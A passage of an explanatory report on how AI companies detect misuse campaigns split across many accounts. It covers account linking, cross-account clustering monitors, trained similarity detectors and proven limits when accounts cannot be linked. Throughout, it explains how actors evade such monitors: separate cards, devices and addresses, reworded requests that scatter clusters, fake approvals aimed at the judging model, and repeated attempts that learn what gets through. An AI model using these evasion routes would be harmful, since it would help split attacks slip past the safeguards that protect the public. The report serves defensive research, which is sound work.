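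Very active accounts also overlap by chance. Pacheco and colleagues suggested testing for this by shuffling the network, and Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They gave rare items more weight, using a formula almost identical to the one above, and then estimated how similar each pair of accounts would be if the items were distributed at random, given how active the accounts and how popular the items were. In one dataset, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair and more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair.

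The researchers tested the method on nine sets of accounts that a platform had attributed to state information operations, mixed with ordinary accounts that posted on related topics. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random operation account above a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one.

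Those scores also leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. An account needed at least ten relevant posts and ten different items of the same type, such as hashtags or links. About half of the 9,822 accounts in the operations qualified, and in another Iranian operation only 9 per cent did. This is a problem for linking AI accounts, which may each have just one card, one device and one sign-up time. A monitor would have to rely on how rare a single overlap is, because there would be few repeated overlaps to add up.

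Another problem with platform labels is that they include only the operations the platform caught. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by planting machine-written campaigns with known members among about a million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the planted campaigns varied those features. SynchroTrap's success in 2013 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an actor who expects it.

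How often an actor reuses an account matters as well. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) planted fake ratings in historical Amazon reviews. Their method first measures how far the ratings in each period depart from the product's normal pattern, beyond what chance would explain, without looking at who posted them. Only then does it give each account the score

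$$S_u=\sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of reviews that account $u$ posted in period $t$ and $d_t$ is the distortion in that period. An account scores highly if it keeps turning up where the ratings look wrong.

The researchers then kept the fake ratings the same and changed only how many identities they came from. Reusing the same identities more often raised the AUC from 0.500, which is no better than guessing, to 0.797. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude disposable identities and identities that nobody can link from one use to the next. The malware developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case, who opened a new account for each piece of work, is in the excluded group.

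### What social platforms have that AI companies lack

Most of these detectors depend on public actions. Someone selling Instagram followers has to make many accounts follow the same user, and someone spreading a story has to get many accounts to share it. That common target links the accounts. A split campaign doesn't need a common target, since its accounts ask for different things. It also doesn't distort a public total, like a product's star rating, that investigators could start from.

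Accounts on AI services don't usually have friend connections, so a very informative kind of data is missing. In *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019) used patterns in friend requests to detect malicious accounts with 99.5 per cent precision and 98.4 per cent recall. The requests were more useful than the resulting friendships. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied 650,000 fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. They found that the accounts had not formed tight-knit groups of friends, so detectors that searched for such groups would have missed them.

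Registration data transfers better to AI accounts. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes Ianus, a system developed for the Chinese messaging service WeChat that links new accounts whose registrations are synchronised or abnormal in similar ways. Ianus can work as soon as an account exists, whereas detectors that rely on behaviour have to wait for the account to do something, by which time the harm may be done. An AI company could do the same with its own sign-up records, but it would mostly find accounts opened in bulk, because three registrations spread over several months would show little synchronisation.

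### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic has given the most detail about linking accounts, mainly when describing the campaigns to copy its models. In February 2026 it reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and produced synchronised traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing. This is essentially the account-attribute network, although Anthropic does not say how it weighted or combined the evidence.

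Linking accounts to each other does not reveal who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied on network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the information sent with a request apart from its text). It used the metadata to trace one campaign to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata from another to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the activity with the developer's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems and confirmed the attribution.

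By September 2026, Anthropic was using metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in reseller networks, and then trying to attribute the whole group to an organisation. It can also match a new account to infrastructure it already knows. While investigating the relay behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, it traced the operator's logins to network equipment that a banned group of accounts had also used.

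OpenAI's system for finding people who return after a ban missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Neither company has published a recall or false positive rate for its account linking. Most of the successes they describe involve hundreds or thousands of accounts, where an actor has many chances to leave the same trace twice.

### Merging strangers

A monitor makes a false merge when it puts two actors' accounts in one cluster. Shared network addresses are an obvious cause, and they are not limited to familiar cases such as offices and universities. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare explain that addresses of the older, still common type ran out years ago. Many internet providers now put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single address. The customers have no say in this and usually don't know about it.

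Websites already restrict these customers more than their traffic seems to warrant. Cloudflare scores requests by how likely they are to come from bots, or automated programs. By that measure, bots sent an average of 7 per cent of requests from provider-shared addresses and 13.1 per cent of those from other addresses, yet websites that use Cloudflare restricted traffic from the shared addresses three times as often. Address sharing is most common in regions that came late to the internet and received few addresses, including much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia, so errors in linking accounts would disproportionately affect people there.

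Rarity weights only partly solve this. Suppose 2,000 people share an address but only three of them have accounts with the AI company. In the company's records, the address looks as rare as the payment card in the table, so it gets the same weight of 12.7. The company would need outside information to know that the address is shared. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to identify shared addresses from signs such as the variety of devices and destinations behind them, and it was right for 98 per cent of the addresses in their test.

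Reseller relays cause a different error, because their accounts do share an operator. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy Anthropic's models with requests from unrelated customers. A detector that linked all 20,000 accounts would correctly group them under one operator but wrongly attribute the customers' requests to that operator.

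The more unrelated accounts a cluster contains, the more likely their combined requests are to look like a plan. In an invented example, one innocent account in 1,000 asks for part A of a harmful project, and the same proportion ask for part B and for part C. The chance of finding all three requests in a cluster of ten unrelated accounts is about one in a million. A cluster of 20,000 would contain about 20 requests for each part, so the monitor would almost certainly find all three even if nobody was planning anything.

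### Missing the actor whose accounts share nothing

The opposite error is a false split, in which one actor's accounts end up in separate clusters or in none. Lowering the threshold can recover accounts with weak ties, but it also causes more false merges. It doesn't help with accounts that share no attributes, because their tie has a weight of zero.

Accounts can be hard to link even if they differ only in some respects. Anthropic reported that Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata eventually revealed it, but a smaller campaign would have produced less metadata to search.

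Cao and colleagues expected cost to limit this kind of evasion. Machines, network addresses and working hours all cost money, so attackers reuse them, and customers who want 10,000 followers by Friday leave little time to spread the work out. The researchers also tried to prove a limit. They showed that if a detection period contains $w$ matching windows, the number of accounts that could use one address without being similar enough to trigger SynchroTrap is less than

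$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2\rfloor}$$

With one-hour windows and a one-week detection period, $w$ is 168 and the proof's limit is about $2\times10^{49}$ accounts. That is too high to matter in practice, so any real protection has to come from the cost.

Spreading accounts across many network addresses already cost little in 2013, when the two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million addresses. The cost matters even less to somebody who needs three accounts rather than thousands. A doctor shopper has to deceive pharmacists who may ask for identification at every visit, while an AI customer may only have to use a different card and device for each account to avoid being linked.

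## Can accounts be linked by what they ask for?

An actor can use a different card, device and network address for each account, but still has to tell the AI company what help they need. The text of those requests contains far more information than a pharmacy record, which lists the drug and quantity but not the conversation behind the prescription. Since 2025, researchers have built several monitors that use this text to find split campaigns, and in most tests they catch more than checking each conversation separately. They work best when the parts of a campaign resemble each other, because dissimilar parts are much harder to connect without knowing who asked for them.

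### Keeping a record for each user

Linking requests is easiest when the company already knows which ones belong together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the company can trace every request to one user through a stable identifier, such as an account. A PDMP is in the same position when all its patients give their real names.

The researchers wrote 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and that weaker, unguarded models cannot answer. Someone with only a weak model would therefore gain by asking a guarded model for help one piece at a time. The researchers tested whether a monitor could tell pieces of these questions from pieces of similar questions that guarded models answer freely. The safety classifier Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.60 when it saw one piece at a time, where guessing scores 0.5. Training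 it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76.

They then gave the monitor a memory. It scores each request, keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones, and passes them together to a classifier. It doesn't simply keep the most recent requests because a run of innocent ones would push the suspicious ones out. The memory raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. A record of past requests seems to help much more when the model can work out how they relate.

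Even so, false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. The researchers also used artificial users, whose histories they assembled by drawing requests at random. They acknowledge that an actor could rotate between accounts, but say that new accounts cost money and may leave other traces.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, do without the stable identifier. Their cross-account monitor compares each new request with earlier ones from all accounts, and decides whether to allow it before the work continues. It has five steps:

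1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness. A standard monitor stops here.
2. A second model turns the same text into a vector $e_t$, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and picks the closest, $j^*=\arg\max_j\langle e_t,c_j\rangle$. If even the closest is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins, and the centre shifts to take account of it.
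4. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out duplicates, and the system adds up the $k$ highest scores in the cluster.
5. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries in its cluster, and allows or refuses it. This happens only if the request is highly suspicious by itself, or if the cluster's total passes a threshold and at least $k$ of its entries pass a minimum. All other requests go straight through.

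Suppose, with hypothetical settings, that a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger the last step, while a cluster needs five entries that each score at least 0.3 and add up to at least 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, add up to 2.25, so the language model would read them together even though none scored close to 0.8.

Clustering saves time. With a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, the system compares each new request with 2,000 clusters instead of a million conversations. Regrouping everything from scratch would take about 500 billion comparisons.

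Under its instructions for the final reading, the model must treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and must not refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security competitions. The output is a decision about one request. The monitor never establishes that two accounts have the same owner, so its clusters are groups of requests, not of accounts. It can refuse an innocent person's request partly because of what other people asked.

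### What the monitor caught

To create test campaigns, the researchers had a weaker AI model split 50 cybersecurity exercises into ordinary-looking jobs for separate copies of a stronger one. They told the monitors to treat these exercises as forbidden, but did not suggest that companies should refuse them. They hid the stronger model's conversations among 10 or 100 times as many benign ones from records of coding and web tasks, and repeated the test with five samples of benign traffic. The standard monitor scored requests with the same language model and instructions as the monitor that looked across conversations, so the comparison mainly measures the value of doing so.

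| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred at the same false positive rate. Set to catch 85 per cent of campaigns, it refused fewer than half as many benign conversations as the standard monitor. These are real gains. But the standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns without any memory, so many of them must have included a conversation that looked suspicious by itself. The results say less about a campaign in which no conversation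 does. (In a separate test on a difficult subset of the exercises, a standard monitor caught only about 20 per cent of the divided attacks at modest false positive rates.)

The two percentages also count different things, campaigns for recall and conversations for the false positive rate. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the people running it already have most of what they need. A monitor that refused 1.47 per cent of conversations at random would catch about 14 per cent of campaigns that had ten conversations each. At the same rate, an innocent person who had 20 conversations in a month would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent.

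Brown and colleagues therefore also measured how many harmful steps an actor completed before the first refusal. At the 99th percentile, which is close to the worst case, actors completed 25.4 steps with the cross-account monitor and 37.2 with the standard one. At the settings used, the monitors caught 85.0 and 68.3 per cent of campaigns respectively, and each missed campaign was counted at its full length. Since both monitors missed far more than 1 per cent of campaigns, the difference probably depends as much on which long campaigns each one missed as on how quickly it caught the rest.

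With the extra checking, about 99 per cent of requests took roughly as long as they would have with the standard monitor, because the system rarely needed the final reading.

A real service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. The researchers report that the advantage of looking across accounts shrinks as benign traffic grows, and that the method works only when a campaign leaves enough related evidence to form a cluster.

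### Two months of adversarial testing

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names and could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments as they worked. Their attempts exposed two weaknesses.

Superficial changes in wording could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, so that none reached the threshold in time. The researchers responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false positives. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the entries by suspicion, and passes on only the most suspicious.

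The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. People who write jailbreaks tend to try variations of the same text, even after changing accounts, and these end up in one cluster. For both jailbreaks and divided attacks, the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a point.

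Some testers tried to deceive the language model that does the final reading, for example with fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions. It also caught all 29 attacks that were split up within one conversation. The researchers still conclude that an actor who works hard enough at concealment can complete part of a task.

### Training a monitor to recognise a shared purpose

The clusters depend on a general-purpose measure of similarity, which mostly reflects subject matter, so it may miss the link between two parts of one project that are about quite different subjects. Sun, Li and colleagues (*TwinGate*, 2026) tried to solve this by training a program to give such parts similar vectors. They assumed the worst case for linkage, a single stream of anonymous requests with no account information.

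The researchers collected about 8,700 harmful projects that AI models had divided into parts, and more than 850,000 benign projects and requests. They used 80 per cent of this material for training and kept the rest for tuning and testing. For each harmful request $i$, the training tries to reduce

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{p}\ln q_{ip},\qquad q_{ip}=\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

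where $z_i$ is the vector of request $i$, the sum over $p$ covers the $n_i$ other requests from the same project, and $\tau$ is a constant. The sum below the line covers every other request in the batch, benign ones included. The loss gets smaller as $z_i$ moves towards the other parts of its own project and away from everything else.

Benign requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes harmful projects away from them but never pulls benign requests towards each other. When the researchers pulled benign projects together too, performance collapsed. They also included each project's original, undivided request in training, which gave the parts a common point to cluster around. Leaving it out made the results substantially worse.

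Once trained, TwinGate compares each new request with all those it has stored. An ordinary, untrained program first looks for a near-duplicate. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the decision it made on the earlier request, which keeps popular innocent requests from forming a suspicious-looking cluster. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the new request if its trained vector is close enough to that of any stored request.

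TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 per cent of the harmful projects that were not in its training data, and blocked fewer than 0.2 per cent of benign requests. The first block came on average at request 2.65, after the actor had received between one and two answers. Waiting for three similar requests before blocking, instead of one, cut recall from 77 to 51 per cent. Sun and colleagues replaced the trained program with a larger untrained one, which did far worse. This is good evidence that ordinary similarity of meaning is not enough to connect the parts of a project.

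The system can handle more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but its memory is limited. One processor held about 6 million past requests before the system slowed sharply, which is only 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests a second. Merging similar old requests helped a lot, and the system still performed well when its memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic. A large service would still need much more hardware to recognise a campaign that lasted for weeks.

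TwinGate's benign requests came from general collections of instructions, so its low false positive rate does not show how it would treat matched benign requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor against matched benign requests, and neither stopped any campaigns within the paper's limits on false blocks.

### Groups of accounts that change together

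Bulk operations give a monitor more to compare, because each account sends many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines whether a company could use the text of requests alone to find campaigns to copy its model, after cards, devices and addresses had failed to connect the accounts.

The method compares whole accounts. It summarises the subjects each account asked about in a week as a vector, and subtracts what would be normal given the previous four weeks of traffic. The result, $y_a$, describes how account $a$ departs from the norm. For each pair of accounts it then calculates

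$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}\quad(a\neq b),\qquad R_{aa}=0$$

A value near 1 means both accounts depart from the norm in the same direction, whether by a little or a lot. Setting $R_{aa}$ to zero stops one person with an unusual hobby from dominating the results. The method picks the group of accounts with the most similar departures from the norm, and raises an alarm if that group stands out more than the groups it found in past weeks.

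Some groups of innocent users always make similar requests. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, or a business's accounts may all run the same script. A misuse campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group, a limit Khilar calls the "benign-coordination barrier". This limit varies over time, so an AI company would have to measure it on its own traffic.

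Khilar planted campaigns of 50 accounts in 17 weeks of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each network address as an account. Three versions of the detector caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms about 2 per cent of the time. When half of each campaign's requests were ordinary, the version described above caught the campaigns in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, depending on the setup, while the other two caught none.

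These results depend heavily on the campaign's share of the accounts. That share was at least 10 per cent in the tests, whereas 50 accounts out of 100,000 would be 0.05 per cent. Khilar found no usable detector for shares of 2.5 per cent or less. The detectors also do not distinguish copying from other coordinated work. An innocent team testing the model from ten accounts set off the same three detectors in 87 to 100 per cent of weeks.

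The method looks more promising as a way to extend links a company has already made. Starting from 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 per cent of the whole campaign. The test favoured the method, because Khilar supplied the campaign's size and set the threshold using the test data. Still, the result suggests that a company could start with accounts linked by a few shared payment cards and find the rest of a bulk operation, provided the remaining accounts were asking for similar things.

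### Requests that look alike and parts that fit together

Clusters of requests look much like the communities of prescribers in Kentucky and Indiana, but the requests are linked because they read alike, and they may come from strangers. Two prescribers are linked because they share a patient, even if one is a dentist and the other an emergency doctor. If a PDMP grouped prescriptions by similarity, it would put all the oxycodone in one cluster and all the sedatives in another, splitting the records of a patient who collected both.

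The same thing can happen to a split campaign. Suppose 1,000 innocent accounts ask for A, another 1,000 for B and another 1,000 for C, while one actor asks for all three, using a separate account for each. Grouping by similarity gives three clusters of 1,001 requests, each with a single request from the campaign. Only one of the roughly one billion ways to pick a request from each cluster matches the campaign.

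The clustering monitor avoids this problem to the extent that the parts of an attack show some sign of their common aim. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of their hacking exercises often did. TwinGate learns less obvious connections from past examples, but all the parts in its training data were made by automatically splitting known kinds of harmful request. Neither method directly tests whether A, B and C would be dangerous if one person had all three.

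Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, do ask this. Experts first list the parts that each kind of harmful project needs. After every session, a language model reads the AI's answers and records which of the listed parts they supplied, as a row of ones and zeros $v_j$. The system combines the rows for all of a user's sessions into one inventory,

$$V=\bigvee_j v_j$$

in which a part is marked 1 if any session supplied it. If $R_T$ is the set of parts that project $T$ needs, the system flags the user when

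$$\frac{|V\cap R_T|}{|R_T|}\geq\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the parts that the company chooses as its threshold. Asking for the same part ten times adds nothing, and neither do any number of innocent sessions. The parts need not resemble each other at all. The method also ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to make up, and considers only what the AI has actually provided.

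Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 simulated histories, some from real ChatGPT conversations and others from attempts at two kinds of harmful project. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages, read together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
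| Inventory of parts (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The paper does not report Magnet's precision, but Magnet's recall and F1 imply that it is about 95 per cent. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. The inventory's further advantage of three percentage points in recall is small, amounting to about five attacks if about half of the histories were attacks.

An inventory covers only the projects that experts have already listed, and it doesn't show when to act, which is difficult to judge even within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested 17 versions of single-conversation monitors, and the better ones distinguished harmful tasks that had been split up from benign ones with an AUC of 0.95. But all of them were poor at raising the first flag between the AI's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

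Most importantly, Magnet adds up the parts separately for each user name. An actor who split three parts across three accounts would have only one part in each inventory. A single inventory for the whole service, or for a cluster of thousands of strangers, would soon contain every part. Isak and Dressman suggest instead combining the inventories of accounts that share a payment method, device or network address, but this would miss accounts that share none of these.

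## How much can a monitor achieve when accounts cannot be linked?

Some split campaigns may leave nothing that connects their accounts, such as a shared card or device or a telling similarity among the requests. A monitor can still stop such a campaign, but only by refusing the same help to innocent people, so the burden on them depends on how many want that help. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which Bowen Sun of the TwinGate team and other researchers released in August 2026, calculates the smallest possible burden and then tests ten policies. The limits it derives hold under strict assumptions that many real campaigns probably don't meet.

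### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose an AI company receives requests for A, B and C from three accounts that it cannot link. In one case, a single actor holds all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, three strangers each want one part and never see the others' answers. The wording, order and timing of the requests are the same in both cases, as are the account histories. The cases differ only in what happens to the answers afterwards, which the company cannot see.

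No rule based on the requests can tell these worlds apart. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. Its history is then also the same at each later request, and so is its decision. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the same random draws could occur in either world. If the monitor allows all three requests, a harmful project succeeds in one world and no harm results in the other. If it blocks one, it either stops an actor or turns away a stranger, and it cannot determine which.

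A prescription database without names would have the same problem, because three records of 30 tablets could belong to one patient with 90 tablets or three patients with 30 each.

Analysing the requests more deeply doesn't help either. The researchers prove that anything the company could calculate from them, including summaries, suspicion scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity, would be the same in both worlds. The proof does not cover evidence from other sources, such as a verified identity.

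The argument shows that both worlds are possible, not that they are equally likely. If a company knew from experience that 99 out of 100 such trios belonged to one actor, it would have good reason to block them. To calculate what must be given up for protection, the researchers therefore need the stronger assumption that, as far as the monitor can tell, the actor's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same part.

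### The limit with one attempt

Under that assumption, the monitor can be sure of blocking the actor's request for a part only if it blocks every request for that part. To keep wrongful blocks to a minimum, it would choose the part that the fewest innocent people want. Suppose there are 1,000 matched benign requests for A, 400 for B and 50 for C. Blocking every request for C stops the project and wrongly blocks 50 requests, whereas blocking every request for A would wrongly block 1,000.

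If 50 is too many, the monitor can block C only some of the time. For example, it could make a hidden random choice at the start of each campaign, with a 10 per cent chance of blocking every request for C. This costs five wrongful blocks on average, and the actor succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The researchers prove that no rule can do better:

$$\text{attack success}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

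$B$ is the average number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during one campaign. $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful project with certainty. $D$ equals the number of matched benign requests for the least-wanted part of each project, added up over all projects. The example has only one project, so $D$ is that project's count, which is 50. $B$ is 5.

The proof is that if the actor's request could be any of the requests for C, the monitor can block it with a probability of 10 per cent only by also blocking 10 per cent of the innocent requests for C. Spreading the blocks over A and B would only block more innocent requests for the same chance of stopping the actor. If there are several projects, the formula gives the success rate for the one the monitor protects least well.

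The monitor can therefore stop a project while refusing few innocent people if the project has even one essential part that they rarely want. If they never ask for that part, the monitor can block it without refusing any of them. Projects are difficult to stop when every part is popular with innocent people.

The researchers' own collection has 91 projects and 11,393 matched benign requests. $D$ is 1,998, so stopping every project would mean blocking 17.54 per cent of the benign requests. A company willing to block 1 per cent of them, or about 114, could not reduce attack success below 94 per cent.

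### Why repeat customers help

The 17.54 per cent figure assumes that every innocent user arrives through a new account, just as the actor does. If innocent users instead return through accounts the company recognises, the monitor can pick one essential part of each project and block the first request for that part from any account it has not seen before.

In the most favourable arrangement, all the matched benign requests for each part came from one stable, recognisable group. The monitor had to block that group only once per project, or 91 requests out of 11,393 (0.80 per cent). The actor always used a new account and never got through. Full protection against the same campaign therefore requires blocking 0.80 per cent of matched benign requests if the innocent users are recognisable and 17.54 per cent if they are not.

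Most services presumably fall in between. The researchers generated 800 random arrangements of innocent users and allowed the monitor to block 1 per cent of matched benign requests. The actor succeeded 80 per cent of the time in the median arrangement, 36 per cent at the 5th percentile and 91 per cent at the 95th. These figures describe simulated arrangements, and nobody has published data on how often real customers seeking sensitive help are regulars.

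A pharmacist who serves only familiar patients would also stop many doctor shoppers. But every patient wrongly refused would be a newcomer, such as someone who has just moved to town.

### How repeated attempts change the limit

A blocked actor can try again, and so can an innocent user. If everyone makes up to $R$ attempts, the limit becomes

$$\text{attack success}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right)$$

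Here $\beta$ is the share of all matched benign requests, counting repeats, that the monitor blocks. The quantity $d$ is the share of innocent users it would have to shut out completely to stop every project.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the monitor stops a share $x$ of campaigns. It then shuts out a share $dx$ of innocent users, who each make $R$ requests and have all of them blocked. Everyone else makes one request, which the monitor allows. The blocked share of requests is therefore

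$$\beta=\frac{R\,dx}{1+(R-1)\,dx}$$

Solving for $x$ and subtracting it from 1 gives the limit.

In the median arrangement, $d$ is 0.0506, so full protection would shut out about 5 per cent of innocent users. If $\beta$ is 1 per cent, attack success with one attempt is $1-0.01/0.0506$, or 80.2 per cent. With sixteen attempts, the term in square brackets is 15.85, and attack success rises to 98.8 per cent.

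| Attempts allowed ($R$) | Attack success | Innocent users shut out completely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

The last column shows why protection gets worse. An innocent user who tries sixteen times uses up sixteen times as much of the monitor's allowance for wrongful blocks, so the monitor can shut out far fewer people. If the company instead limited the share of innocent *users* shut out to 1 per cent, attack success would stay at 80.2 per cent however many attempts people made. The researchers also derive this version, and its formula doesn't contain $R$.

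The choice between capping requests and capping users also matters for repeat customers. With a cap of 1 per cent of requests, the most favourable arrangement stops every campaign at one attempt, but attack success rises to 37 per cent after two attempts and 92 per cent after sixteen. With a cap of 1 per cent of users, it would still stop every campaign, because that requires shutting out only 0.80 per cent of users.

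However, all these figures assume a monitor that blocks every attempt at the part it has chosen. A real monitor may block one request and allow another for the same thing. If each attempt at part $i$ gets through with probability $r_i$, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining every part is

$$V_R=\prod_i\left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right]$$

If an actor needs to get three parts through and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance, the actor succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time with one attempt per part and 91 per cent of the time with five. This effect does not depend on how the company counts wrongful blocks.

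The actor also learns from each decision what the monitor allows. The monitor gets no comparable feedback, because it doesn't find out whether it blocked an actor or an innocent user. The researchers simulated actors who saw only whether each of their own requests was allowed. Those using a standard learning algorithm reached a median success rate of 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for those who never changed their approach.

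### Tests on 91 projects

To test actual monitors, the researchers invented 500 cyber-related programming projects and ran them only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop their procedure and screened the other 491. A project qualified if two commercial models refused it outright and a smaller model without refusal training could complete it only by combining a commercial service's answers to separate requests. This left 262.

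They then generated benign requests for the same parts, varying the language, setting and type of organisation. They kept a request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the actor's request. In 91 of the projects, every part had at least ten of these matched benign requests. Together the projects had 365 parts.

The researchers repeatedly changed which of the requests for a part belonged to the actor, while keeping everything the monitor could see the same, so that the monitor could not recognise the actor's requests by some quirk of wording. This builds the theory's main assumption into the test, so the results show how monitors perform if the assumption is true, not whether it is true of real campaigns.

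The policies were allowed to wrongly block at most 1 per cent of matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of ordinary, unrelated ones. The researchers set the thresholds on separate projects, then tested the policies on 21 projects of familiar kinds and 23 of kinds new to the monitors. The table gives the results for one attempt, and its "Blocked" column shows the share of matched benign requests that were blocked.

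| Policy | Familiar kinds: attack success | Blocked | New kinds: attack success | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| General safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
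| Comparison with known projects | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Neutral record of what each request would provide | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact inventory for the whole service | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

All ten policies, one of which was to have no defence, either exceeded a cap or stopped almost nothing. Of those that stayed within both caps on familiar projects, the running summary did best, but it still let 97.6 per cent of attacks succeed. Several monitors blocked nothing because the researchers found no more useful threshold that met both caps.

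Where matched benign requests were most common, every policy within the caps let at least 99.4 per cent of attacks on new kinds of project succeed when the actor had one attempt, and all of them when the actor had two. Monitors did better when there was only one matched benign request for each of the actor's requests. In that case, the running summary cut attack success to 39.8 per cent, although it rose to 84.2 per cent when the actor could make five attempts. This fits the theory, in which protection involves a smaller trade-off when few innocent people want the same help.

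The last row of the table shows that knowing exactly what each request supplies doesn't make up for not knowing who sent it. The policy in that row resembles the Magnet inventory, but the researchers labeled every request with the exact part it would supply, so the policy could not misclassify any. With one inventory for the whole service, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of matched benign requests, because requests from unrelated users kept adding up to complete projects. With a separate inventory for each account, it blocked no benign requests but also stopped no attacks, because the actor used a new account for each part.

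### What a correct registry would add

The researchers also tried a reference policy that had information on who combined the answers. It blocked a request only if the answer would give one actor the last missing part of a project, and it stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests.

This is roughly the position of a prescriber using a PDMP in which every patient's name is correct. But the reference policy used even more information than a PDMP contains, because it tracked where each answer ended up. A PDMP records who collected the tablets, but not whether two patients later sold them to the same dealer.

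The reference policy also did no harm to innocent users partly because the researchers defined them as people who never collect all the parts of a project. In reality, a professional security tester might legitimately need A, B and C. A company that could link accounts perfectly would still have to decide what to do about such customers.

### How realistic is the worst case?

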